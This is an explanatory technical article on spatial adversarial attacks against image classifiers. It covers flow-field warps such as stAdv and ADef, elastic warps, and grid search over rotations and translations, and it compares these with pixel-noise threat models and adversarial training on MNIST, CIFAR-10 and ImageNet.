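# Elastic warps and spatial transformations as attacks on image classifiers

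## Images, pixel noise and warps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. Each number is a multiple of 1/255 between 0 and 1, because ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness. Much of the research on attacking classifiers uses three public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual version of ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

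Classifiers that score well on these collections can fail on a picture that someone has altered slightly and deliberately. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition. For a classifier C and an image x, an *adversarial example* is an image x′ that looks much like x to a person but gets a different label, C(x′) ≠ C(x). A computer can immediately check whether the labels differ, but nobody has an exact formula for whether two images look alike to a person. Every attack and defence therefore uses a substitute, usually a limit on how far the pixel values may change. A picture can also change because its content moves, for example when it shifts a pixel to the left, turns by a few degrees, or bends a little as if printed on rubber. Any such change is a *warp*. A person barely notices a small warp, yet it may change the pixel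 values a great deal.

### The threat model and its usual noise limit

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) splits it into a goal, a strategy space and knowledge, and treats a setting that omits any of these as incomplete. The attacker knows the network's architecture and weights in a white-box attack, but sees only inputs and outputs in a black-box attack. For a given image, the strategy space is a *perturbation set*, which contains all the altered versions that the threat model allows.

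The commonest perturbation set is a ball in some Lp norm. Write r for the list of changes to all the pixel values. Then

‖r‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |rⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and ‖r‖∞ = maxⱼ |rⱼ|.

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ is the size of the largest single change, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture rise or fall by up to eight brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses that limit. It takes its networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for hardened classifiers, and its settings are all noise limits: L∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

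To find the worst point in such a ball, an attacker usually runs *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The network's loss L measures how badly it does on the correct label, and its gradient tells the attacker which way to push each pixel value to make the loss grow. PGD repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

Every value moves by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set. This is a *first-order attack* because it uses only gradients. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on this evidence, which came from L∞ noise, they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any other first-order attack.

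The same work gave *adversarial training* its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over weights θ of the average, over the data, of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

S is the perturbation set and y the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates anew for every batch of images, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images PGD finds. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that with T attack steps, each batch takes T + 1 times as much computation as in normal training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that adversarial training gave a *robust accuracy* (the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack) of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. A year later, when other researchers retested nine defences, adversarial training kept 47% on CIFAR-10, while six of the other eight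 fell to 9% or less.

If the loss stays small for every perturbation in S, no perturbation in S fools the network, but this guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S. Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball as S and left richer notions of visual similarity for future research.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that someone who can edit images inside a company's data stream, and who also holds the network's weights, could just as well change the prediction directly. This is a fair objection to studying such attacks, but it is weaker for warps than for carefully computed pixel noise, because cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre without any attacker. Engstrom and colleagues give this as their reason for studying rotations and translations.

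### How a warp produces an image

Let p be the position of a pixel in the output image, and let f(p) be a two-dimensional displacement. The warped image is

x′(p) = x(p + f(p)).

The *flow field* is the list of all the displacements, one per pixel. Each displacement starts at an output pixel and points to the place in the original image where that pixel gets its value. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this convention. When a picture shifts to the left, each output pixel therefore takes its value from a point to its right. Working backward like this gives every output pixel exactly one value, whereas moving the original pixels forward would leave holes wherever none landed.

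The reading point p + f(p) seldom falls exactly on a pixel. It falls inside a square with a pixel at each corner, a fraction a of the way across and b of the way up. *Bilinear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the four corners:

value = (1−a)(1−b)·x₀₀ + a(1−b)·x₁₀ + (1−a)b·x₀₁ + ab·x₁₁.

*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives an example of how to interpolate a value at a point inside a square. From left to right, the top corners have values 3 and 7, and the bottom corners have values 5 and 9. The point is three quarters of the way across and halfway up. Interpolating along the top edge gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, and along the bottom edge 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. The value at the point is halfway between these, which is 7.

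If the reading point moves a tenth of a pixel to the right, the value rises by 0.4, because it climbs at a rate of 4 per pixel in that direction. The value has a well-defined slope everywhere inside the square. At the borders the slope may jump, but the value does not. The output image is therefore differentiable in f except at those borders, and an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss back through the interpolation to the displacements. Gradient methods can then search over flow fields in the way PGD searches over pixel values. Each new pixel is an average of existing values, so it stays within the allowed range without clipping.

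### A quarter of a pixel at an edge

Take two neighbouring pixels on either side of a sharp vertical edge, the left one dark at 0.1 and the right one bright at 0.9. Let the dark pixel read its value from a quarter of a pixel to the right. It becomes

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

Moving an edge by a quarter of a pixel can change a pixel's value by 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the common L∞ limit of 8/255. Few people would notice the movement. In a flat region, where neighbouring pixels share one value, the same displacement changes nothing.

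The same shift can also be large in L2. Suppose the edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image and the whole image shifts by that quarter pixel. One column of 32 pixels changes, and each pixel's three colour values change by 0.2. The L2 size of the change is 0.2 × √96, or about 1.96, roughly four times the usual limit of 0.5.

The general rule behind the example is a first-order expansion. Fix p and slide the reading point along the arrow, so that it sits at p + t·f(p) with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the value starts to change at the rate ∇x(p)·f(p), where ∇x(p) is the image gradient, the slope of brightness across and up the picture. If the slope stays about the same over the length of the arrow, then

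x(p + f(p)) ≈ x(p) + ∇x(p)·f(p).

At the edge above, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. This is exact because bilinear interpolation is linear between adjacent pixels in a row or column. The slope must be the one on the side the arrow points to. For a diagonal step within one square, the formula omits the term ab·(x₀₀ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₁₁). For displacements of several pixels it is often useless, because the reading point may have crossed the edge into another part of the image.

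Where the expansion holds, a warp acts like pixel noise of size ∇x(p)·f(p). If no displacement f(p) is longer than ρ pixels, the value at p can change by at most ρ·|∇x(p)|. This bound is large at edges and zero on plain surfaces. Moving pixels along an edge also has no effect, because the displacement is then perpendicular to the gradient. In a colour image, the same displacement applies to all three values at a pixel, so the attacker chooses two numbers per pixel instead of the three available with additive noise.

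*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) uses the same expansion to build an attack. A small displacement at p changes the network's output by the network's sensitivity to that pixel value multiplied by the slope of the image there, so the attack's displacements are concentrated at edges. The measured sizes fit the edge example well. On two ImageNet classifiers, the longest displacement in a successful warp averaged 0.56 and 0.60 pixels, while the largest change in any pixel value averaged 0.19 and 0.20 (48/255 and 52/255), at least twelve times the ImageNet limit now in use.

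### Why neither set contains the other

The edge example shows that a small warp can produce an image far outside the noise ball. The noise ball also contains images that no warp can produce. Every warp of a uniform grey image is the same grey image, as long as no reading point leaves the frame, but the L∞ ball around it contains every pattern that changes each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. Warps are limited on other images too. Bilinear interpolation only averages values that already occur in an image, so no warp can raise the image's maximum brightness, which noise can do easily.

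The two sets overlap. If ρ times the steepest slope in the image is below ε, then to first order every warp with displacements no longer than ρ stays inside the L∞ ball of radius ε. For an edge of height 0.8 and ε = 8/255, this limits ρ to about 1/25 of a pixel. A network trained against noise therefore has some protection against warps this small, but no guarantee against larger ones.

Geometry alone cannot show whether a trained network will resist perturbations it was not trained against, and measurements are mixed. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained against L2 noise has 84% robust accuracy against that noise, 63% against smoothed elastic warps and 5% against free flow fields. A second network, trained on elastic warps, has 79% against those warps and 77% against L2 noise, but below 1% against free flow fields and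 0% against L∞ noise. "Noise" and "warps" are therefore too coarse as categories, because robustness depends largely on the type and size of the warp.

### Three families of warps

The most permissive family is the free flow field, in which each pixel has its own arrow. At two numbers per arrow, that makes 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 100,352 for one of 224 × 224 pixels. Without a further condition, the attacker could scramble the picture completely. Xiao and colleagues discourage this in their attack, stAdv, by minimising the sum of a term that favours the wrong label and a weighted smoothness penalty. The penalty adds up the length of the difference between the two arrows in every pair of neighbouring pixels. Shifting the whole image by ten pixels gives every pixel the same arrow, so the penalty is zero and does not by itself limit translation. Nor does stAdv set a fixed ceiling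 on the penalty, although Mucsányi and colleagues describe it as though it did, so different images can end up with different amounts of distortion.

Alaifari and colleagues limit the longest displacement vector in the flow field to at most three pixels in their experiments. They warn that the size of a flow field is not a distance between images, because two different fields can produce the same image. In a region of uniform color, almost any two fields will do so. This warning applies to any limit on the size of a flow field.

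*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) keeps elastic warps smooth by blurring the displacement field. The attacker chooses a raw field W whose horizontal and vertical components each stay within ±ε at every pixel. A Gaussian blur, 25 × 25 pixels wide with a standard deviation of about 3, then turns W into the field V that warps the 224 × 224 image. If the blur's weights sum to one, the central weight is below 2%, so an isolated large displacement in W has little effect on V. To move any part of the image visibly, the attacker needs many neighbouring displacements in W to point in similar directions.

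Random elastic warps long predate the attacks and were first used to improve classifiers. Simard and colleagues wanted more training digits than MNIST had, so they blurred random displacement fields, scaled them up and applied them to MNIST's digits to imitate the wobble of a writing hand. This lowered the error rate of a simple two-layer network from 1.6% to 0.7%. They also described how the width of the blur changes the warp. With almost no blur, the field is random and breaks up the digit. A moderate width bends the digit elastically, a large one distorts it almost affinely (stretching, shearing, turning), and a very large one shifts the whole digit.

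At that far end lies the third family, global rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues describe each with three numbers, an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). Measured from the centre of the image, the content at (u, v) goes to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv.

Rotations are limited to 30° in either direction and shifts to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet images of 299 × 299. A point at distance r from the centre moves 2r·sin(θ/2), so a 30° rotation moves the content at the middle of a CIFAR-10 border about eight pixels, far outside the range where the first-order formula holds. The attacker can move pixels this far but has only a few parameters to choose, so trying a grid of combinations is feasible. Doing so reduced the accuracy of one standard CIFAR-10 network from 93% to 3%.

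### When a warp changes the right answer

A perturbation set makes sense only if every image in it still deserves its original label. Otherwise, the test marks correct answers as wrong. For example, a 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) concludes that only small rotations of digits should count as harmless, and suggests a range such as ±30°. Rotations well short of 180° can also make digits ambiguous. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026), which tests digit classifiers at angles up to 90°, lists both 2 and 5 and 6 and 9 as pairs that rotation can confuse.

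A safe limit may also differ from class to class. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) deformed MNIST digits for training, rotating or shearing most by up to 15° but 1s and 7s by no more than 7.5°, because those two look alike. A single limit for all ten digits is therefore too strict for some or too loose for others.

Noise limits have the same weakness, though it took longer to demonstrate. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would alter the label people gave. Within an L∞ limit of 0.4, then in use for MNIST, an automated search changed the human label for 37 of 100 digits, and careful editing by hand changed it for 88. One network was mathematically certified to have 87% accuracy under any noise up to that limit,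 but it agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The certificate was valid, and the network kept its answers as guaranteed, but the correct answers had changed.

A better distance measure will not remove the difficulty completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks same-label images as closer than different-label ones is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Budgets therefore depend on human judgement. Kang and colleagues include this judgement in their procedure. They strengthen each attack until either a network trained against it falls below 25% accuracy or the images begin to confuse people, and they set the maximum at that point.

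## Flow-field attacks: moving pixels smoothly to change a label

A flow-field attack has to find arrows that change the label, with neighbouring arrows similar enough that a person still sees the same object. stAdv, the attack of Xiao and colleagues, does this by minimising a single formula, while ADef solves a series of small linear equations. Both fool ordinary networks almost every time. Their results against networks trained on noise are harder to interpret, because the researchers made the two sets of warps on different networks and with different size limits.

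### The stAdv objective

stAdv is a targeted attack. The attacker picks a wrong label t in advance, say "bird" for a picture of an aeroplane, and searches for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term measures how far label t is from winning. A classifier computes a score gᵢ for every label i and outputs the label with the highest score. Xiao and colleagues borrow their loss from a well-known noise attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually called C&W:

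L_adv(f) = max( max over i ≠ t of gᵢ(x′) − g_t(x′), κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest score on the warped image x′ among all labels other than the target t. If t is "bird", with a score of 2.1, and the highest-scoring other label is "aeroplane", with 5.3, the loss is 3.2. The constant κ is the value at which the loss stops falling. These experiments use κ = 0, so the loss stops falling once the score for "bird" equals the highest score among the other labels.

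The second term is the smoothness penalty. Written out, it is

L_flow(f) = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, of ‖f(p) − f(q)‖.

This penalty is a *total variation*, a measure borrowed from image denoising. Suppose that along a row of eleven pixels the arrows grow from 0 to 1 pixel in length. The differences between neighbours add up to 1 whether the arrows grow in ten equal steps or the first ten stay at zero and the last jumps to 1. The penalty discourages differences between neighbours, but along a row it is the same for a gradual bend as for a sudden tear. A penalty on squared differences would be 0.1 for the bend and 1 for the tear.

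The weight τ sets how much the roughness penalty counts relative to the score gap. Xiao and colleagues use τ = 0.05, so narrowing the gap by one unit offsets up to 20 extra units of roughness. For the sample pictures in their appendix, they tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 and looked for the least deformation that still fooled the classifier. While "aeroplane" has the higher score, both terms affect the arrows. Once "bird" catches up, only the penalty does, and it makes the arrows more alike until "bird" is about to fall behind again. The finished image therefore tends to lie very close to the boundary between the two labels.

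L-BFGS, a standard numerical solver, performs the minimisation. Unlike plain gradient descent, which uses only the current slope, it also compares recent slopes to estimate how the slope is changing, and uses that estimate to choose the direction and length of each step. Storing the estimate in full would take about four million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, so the solver keeps only a short history. It tries a long step first and shortens it until the objective falls far enough.

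### Undefended networks

Xiao and colleagues used stAdv to attack three small MNIST networks (A, B and C) and two CIFAR-10 networks. The attack produced the chosen wrong label for 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of the digits, respectively. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 99.56% of images on a ResNet32 and almost as many (98.84%) on a wide ResNet34, even though the wide ResNet34 has about a hundred times as many parameters and a higher clean accuracy (95.8% against 93.2%).

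The longest arrows lie near edges, as the first-order expansion predicts. On a digit 0 that the network read as a 2, the arrows cluster along the stroke and sometimes point in opposite directions on neighbouring stretches. In a street photograph labelled "mountain bike", nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. When Xiao and colleagues warped the same photograph towards the labels "goldfish", "Maltese dog" and "tabby cat", the arrows changed direction but stayed in much the same area.

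### What viewers noticed

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could see the warps by showing 93 online workers pairs of images, each an original beside its warped version, for two seconds per pair. The workers then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. They picked the warped one in 47.01% of 2,740 judgements, compared with the 50% expected if both looked equally realistic. If the judgements were independent, guessing would give between about 48% and 52% in 95 of 100 such studies, so the workers did notice a difference, but a small one.

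Two later studies gave viewers more time and a harder question. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, left each pair of images on screen until the viewer decided whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Viewers called 50.51% of the stAdv pairs the same, compared with 87.01% of the pairs that really were identical. The study used only ten original images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SSTA*, allowed 100 seconds per image and unlimited zoom, and viewers spotted the alteration in more than 90% of judgements on stAdv images.

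Viewing time explains only part of this spread, because the warps probably differed too. Both later groups measured their stAdv images with LPIPS, a score that compares a network's internal activations on two pictures and is near zero when they look alike. On images from the same 2017 competition, Aydin and colleagues report an average of 0.021 and Liu and colleagues 0.16, more than seven times as much. The two groups attacked different networks at different resolutions, with no fixed limit on the warp to keep the distortion comparable. LPIPS is also an imperfect measure here, because Ghildyal (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used stAdv to reverse its results. It is therefore fair to call a mild warp "imperceptible" at a quick glance, but the distortion in at least some stAdv images is visible on inspection.

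### Were the defended networks attacked directly?

In the stAdv paper, Xiao and colleagues also tested networks that had already been adversarially trained on L∞ noise. The training used PGD, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step), or an ensemble method with noise generated on other networks. Across all fifteen defended networks, stAdv examples succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while noise from FGSM or C&W succeeded 1% to 23% of the time. The table gives the results for the PGD-trained networks, with a later retest by Aydin and colleagues in the last row.

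| PGD-trained network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST, B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 (retest) | 32% | 68% | 27% |

The first five rows seem to report a *transfer* test, in which each warp was made on an undefended network and then shown to a defended one, rather than a comparison of warps and noise made directly against defended networks. Xiao and colleagues write that they generated examples in the white-box setting and then tested the defences "against these samples". They describe the samples as generated against models A, B and C and the two ResNets, names that elsewhere in the paper refer to the undefended networks.

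The noise columns support this reading. The wide ResNet34 design comes from code published by Mądry's group, whose strongest direct noise attacks cut a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46%, so it misclassified more than half the test images. A direct C&W attack at the same noise limit should succeed far more often than 13.9% of the time, whereas noise made for a different network could easily have a success rate that low.

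Transfer matters because an attack can look weak only because its examples were made for a different network. In another experiment in the same paper, averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square before the image reached the network restored the right label for 45% and 50% of the stAdv examples on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and for 59% to 80% on MNIST. When Xiao and colleagues built the averaging into the network and ran the attack on the combination, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. By analogy, the rates of 28% to 50% probably understate how often stAdv could succeed if it were run directly on the defended networks.

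The other problem with the table favours the warps. The noise had to stay within 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the same limits the defended networks had trained against. The networks had not trained against warps, and stAdv's penalty set no fixed limit on their size. The table is therefore decent evidence that noise training leaves a network open to some warps, but it cannot show that warps are several times as dangerous as noise.

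In the retest, Aydin and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ResNet50 networks, and C&W noise fooled more images than stAdv, reversing the earlier order. The rates were 68% and 27% on a PGD-trained network, 66% and 30% on an FGSM-trained network, and 91% and 74% after ensemble training. Aydin and colleagues were presenting a competing attack and used their own reimplementation of stAdv. It fooled 97.3% of images on an undefended network, so the code was not simply broken, but I would not trust either ranking very far.

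A better comparison limits the size of the warp in advance. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They let each pixel take its value from at most 1.6 pixels away in either direction and did not count examples that exceeded this limit. They too found that networks trained only on noise or only on spatial changes stayed vulnerable to the other.

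### ADef: repeated linear steps

ADef also sets a limit by allowing no arrow longer than three pixels. It adapts DeepFool, an earlier noise attack that repeatedly estimates the shortest path to the boundary between two labels.

Let G(f) be the score of some wrong label minus the score of the correct one, after warping the image by f. With no warp G is negative, and the label flips when G rises above zero. For small arrows,

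G(f) ≈ G(0) + Σ over p of d(p)·f(p),

where d(p) is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by the slope of the image there. ADef needs the right-hand side to equal zero. That is one equation with thousands of unknowns, so countless flow fields solve it. ADef takes the solution with the smallest sum of squared arrow lengths:

f(p) = −G(0) · d(p) / Σ over q of |d(q)|².

Suppose the correct label leads by 0.5 and only two pixels matter, with sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.4 per pixel of movement. The squared sensitivities sum to 0.25, so ADef moves the two pixels by 0.6 and 0.8, which closes the gap because 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Moving both by about 0.71 would also close it, with a shorter longest displacement. ADef minimises the sum of squared displacements but reports the longest displacement, so the reported figure is an upper estimate of what the attack needed.

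The equation is only an approximation, so ADef applies the warp, checks the label, recomputes d on the warped image and repeats. On average, it needed four rounds for ImageNet photographs and four to seven for MNIST digits. In each round, a Gaussian blur smooths the arrows, and a rescaling makes the blurred field satisfy the same equation. On MNIST, ADef computes a step towards each of the nine wrong labels and uses the step whose longest arrow is shortest. On ImageNet, it only computes a step towards the runner-up label.

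Alaifari and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of digits for two MNIST networks, and on 98.94% and 99.78% of photographs for two ImageNet networks. The digits needed larger displacements than the photographs, averaging 1.2 and 1.1 pixels in images only 28 pixels wide. The largest change in a pixel value averaged about 0.75 across the digits, two and a half times the usual MNIST noise limit of 0.3.

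They also trained new copies of both MNIST networks, some on PGD noise and some on ADef's warps, and attacked each directly. ADef fooled the PGD-trained copies on 6.67% and 20.35% of digits and the ADef-trained copies on 54.16% and 45.07%, so training on noise protected better against warps than training on warps did. PGD noise fooled both ADef-trained networks every time.

Alaifari and colleagues do not explain this, and they want to see ImageNet results before drawing conclusions. A possible reason is that ADef stops at the first warp that changes the label, while adversarial training requires the warp with the highest loss in the whole perturbation set. A network trained only on warps that barely change the label can classify them correctly by moving its decision boundary slightly, and the next run of ADef then makes a slightly larger warp.

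One of these networks has the same layers as model C in the stAdv paper, and both groups trained their copies against PGD noise of up to 0.3. On this architecture, stAdv examples transferred from another network produced a chosen wrong label 28.1% of the time. ADef attacked the network directly and counted any wrong label as a success, but succeeded only 20.35% of the time. A transferred attack that needs a specific label would normally do worse than a direct attack that doesn't. Either the stAdv warps were larger than ADef's three-pixel limit allowed, or ADef searched poorly on the defended network.

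### Shuffled pixels or bent shapes

Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that flow attacks change the geometry of images little. In MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and Caltech-256 photographs of everyday objects, the attack mostly swapped and blurred pixels within small regions and left the object's outline intact. Changing the weight on the smoothness penalty did not affect this pattern. Descriptions of these attacks, including the one by Jordan and colleagues, often say instead that noise alters an image's texture and warps alter its geometry.

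They give two reasons. First, moving a few pixels where the colour changes sharply is enough to change the label, so the search doesn't need to make larger changes. Second, no term in the objective describes a rotation, a stretch or any other coherent change of shape. The total variation penalty may be a third reason, since it is no larger for an abrupt jump between arrows in the flow field than for a gradual bend of the same total size.

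The evidence for local shuffling consists of example images, without a measure of how often it happens, and there are exceptions. On MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues saw the top of a 4 curl over until it looked more like a 9. But their ImageNet measurements fit the general finding. Without smoothing the arrows, ADef succeeded on 99.12% of photographs. As the blur widened to standard deviations of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, success fell to 95.91%, 86.66% and 67.54%, and the average longest displacement more than doubled. Smooth bends can still fool the network, but they have to be bigger. Part of the decline comes from the three-pixel limit, which is strict for very smooth fields because a large region can slide four pixels together without anybody noticing.

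If flow attacks mainly disturb pixel values at edges, noise training should help against them, and Sun and colleagues found that it does. PGD training raised average accuracy under flow attacks of several strengths from 9% to 72% on CIFAR-10, from 35% to 88% on Caltech-256, and from 14% to 38% on MNIST. But under an attack that rotates, shifts and stretches the whole image, PGD training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 19%.

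The size of the warps probably explains much of the difference between datasets. On CIFAR-10 the attack took at most 15 steps of 0.001 each, so from an undistorted start no displacement could exceed 0.015 in either direction. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as is usual for such sampling grids, that is a quarter of a pixel. The same calculation gives about a sixtieth of a pixel for a Caltech-256 photograph 224 pixels wide, and 2.8 pixels for MNIST. Noise training protected best where the warps were smallest and least where they were largest, although the MNIST network had trained on roughly ten times as much noise. This pattern is to be expected, because small warps are close to bounded noise. It also makes it less surprising that a network trained on L2 noise in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* kept just 5% accuracy against free flow fields.

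The stAdv attack is geometric in its mechanism, since it changes an image only by moving content. But calling it geometric is misleading as a description of the result, because a network that resists stAdv may still fail when an object leans or turns, and bent objects may be no trouble for a network that stAdv fools.

Attacks that reshape objects need a search designed to do so. *AutoFFS* (2026), a method for planning facial feminisation surgery, is an unusual example because the change of shape is its purpose. It warps a three-dimensional scan until a group of classifiers assigns the scan to the target class. It moves a coarse grid of control points instead of single pixels, and it penalises the squared second derivatives of the displacement, so sudden jumps are penalised far more than gentle curves.

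### Universal, masked and colour-only warps

Later variants restrict what the arrows move or apply the same arrows to many images. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, trained a small network to produce one flow field and one noise pattern that together fool a classifier on most images. They replaced stAdv's open-ended penalty with a hard limit on the typical difference between neighbouring arrows, because straight lines looked wavy above that limit. Noise alone, limited to 0.04, fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 84% of images, and adding the warp raised this to 90%. On the ImageNet network that resisted noise best, the warp raised success from 91% to 98%. Combining warps and noise can produce images that neither can produce alone, as Jordan and colleagues prove for pictures with both flat and high-contrast areas. The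 saliency-masked attack of Liu and colleagues locates the main object and warps only that region, enlarging the region and the displacement limit if the attack fails. It succeeded on 99.86% to 100% of images on five ImageNet networks. Plain stAdv achieved 100% on all five, so the benefit of masking is that the changes are harder to see. Viewers judged 89% of the masked warps unmodified. Aydin and colleagues separate a picture into brightness and colour and warp only the colour. Viewers called 78% of these images the same as the original, and the attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network 98% of the time without any smoothness penalty. Keeping brightness fixed preserves nearly all the visible outlines, which is further evidence that a flow attack can work without bending anything. Converting the input to greyscale removes the attack but also cuts accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.7%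 to 86.3%.

stAdv's original objective, the sum of adversarial loss and flow smoothness, is still in use. It is one of the options in *ARMOR* (2026), a system that chooses and blends attacks against fake-image detectors. *STBA* (2024) adapts flow attacks to an attacker who sees only the network's outputs and can make a limited number of queries.

The strongest recent result against a network trained against PGD noise comes from radar. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps radar images of ten types of vehicle with a thin-plate spline, a formula that spreads the movement of nine control points smoothly over the picture. The attacker therefore chooses only 18 numbers and cannot move pixels individually. The centre point, which covers the vehicle, may move only a little, but the eight around it may move further because radar classifiers rely heavily on the background. Averaged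 over eight undefended networks, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.0% for PGD noise. On a network trained against PGD noise, the success rates were 63.0% and 48.3%.

Those noise figures are low for undefended networks. PGD, for example, fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Aydin and colleagues on every image. The warp's lead over noise therefore depends on the two budgets, which have no common unit. The result still shows that a smooth warp with very few parameters can fool a noise-trained classifier, at least where most of the image is background that can be distorted without touching the target. Producing such a warp in a real radar signal, rather than a stored image, remains unsolved.

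## Grid search over rotations and translations

A rotation-translation attack leaves the attacker only three numbers to choose, the angle θ and the shift (δu, δv). With so few, an attacker can ignore gradients and simply try one combination after another. Engstrom and colleagues did this in 2017 and compared the results with two other searches. Write T(x; δu, δv, θ) for the image x after a rotation by θ about its centre and then a shift by (δu, δv). All three searches try to solve

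max over δu, δv, θ of L( T(x; δu, δv, θ), y ),

with θ limited to 30° in either direction and each shift to about 10% of the image size.

### Three searches, one target

Grid search tries five equally spaced values for each of the horizontal and vertical shifts and 31 for the angle, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 candidates per image. On CIFAR-10 the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are two degrees apart. An image counts as robust only if the network labels all 775 versions correctly. The unaltered image is one of the 775, so accuracy under grid search cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. It can still overestimate robustness, because the network may misclassify versions that fall between grid points, and on ImageNet neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart.

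Worst-of-10 draws ten random combinations of angle and shifts and keeps the one with the highest loss. The first-order attack starts from one random combination and takes 200 PGD steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. It computes the gradient with respect to the angle and shifts by backpropagating through the bilinear interpolation. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Network | Unaltered images | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
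|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

### Why following the gradient fails

For pixel noise, PGD is the standard strong attack. Here it does worse than ten random guesses on all five networks in the table.

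On the standard CIFAR-10 network, a single random transformation with no optimisation leaves 60.93% accuracy. The gradient attack leaves 62.69% after 200 steps, so the steps gained nothing over a random starting point. The ImageNet results are similar, with 63.39% for one random transformation and 63.12% for the gradient attack. Among the standard networks, the gradient steps helped only on MNIST, where one random transformation leaves 94.23%.

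To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots have many peaks, most of them low. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. PGD took 200 steps of 1%, enough to cross the whole range, so its failure was not due to too short a search.

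Some of the bumps probably arise because a rotation moves nearly every pixel at once. The slope of the loss in θ is therefore a sum of thousands of small positive and negative effects, each of which depends on the brightness slope at the point in the original image that supplies the pixel's value. After about a pixel of movement, many of these points have crossed into a different square of the image, and the sum may change sign. So the gradient is reliable only for the next pixel or so of movement, while the attack may move content near the border by eight pixels or more.

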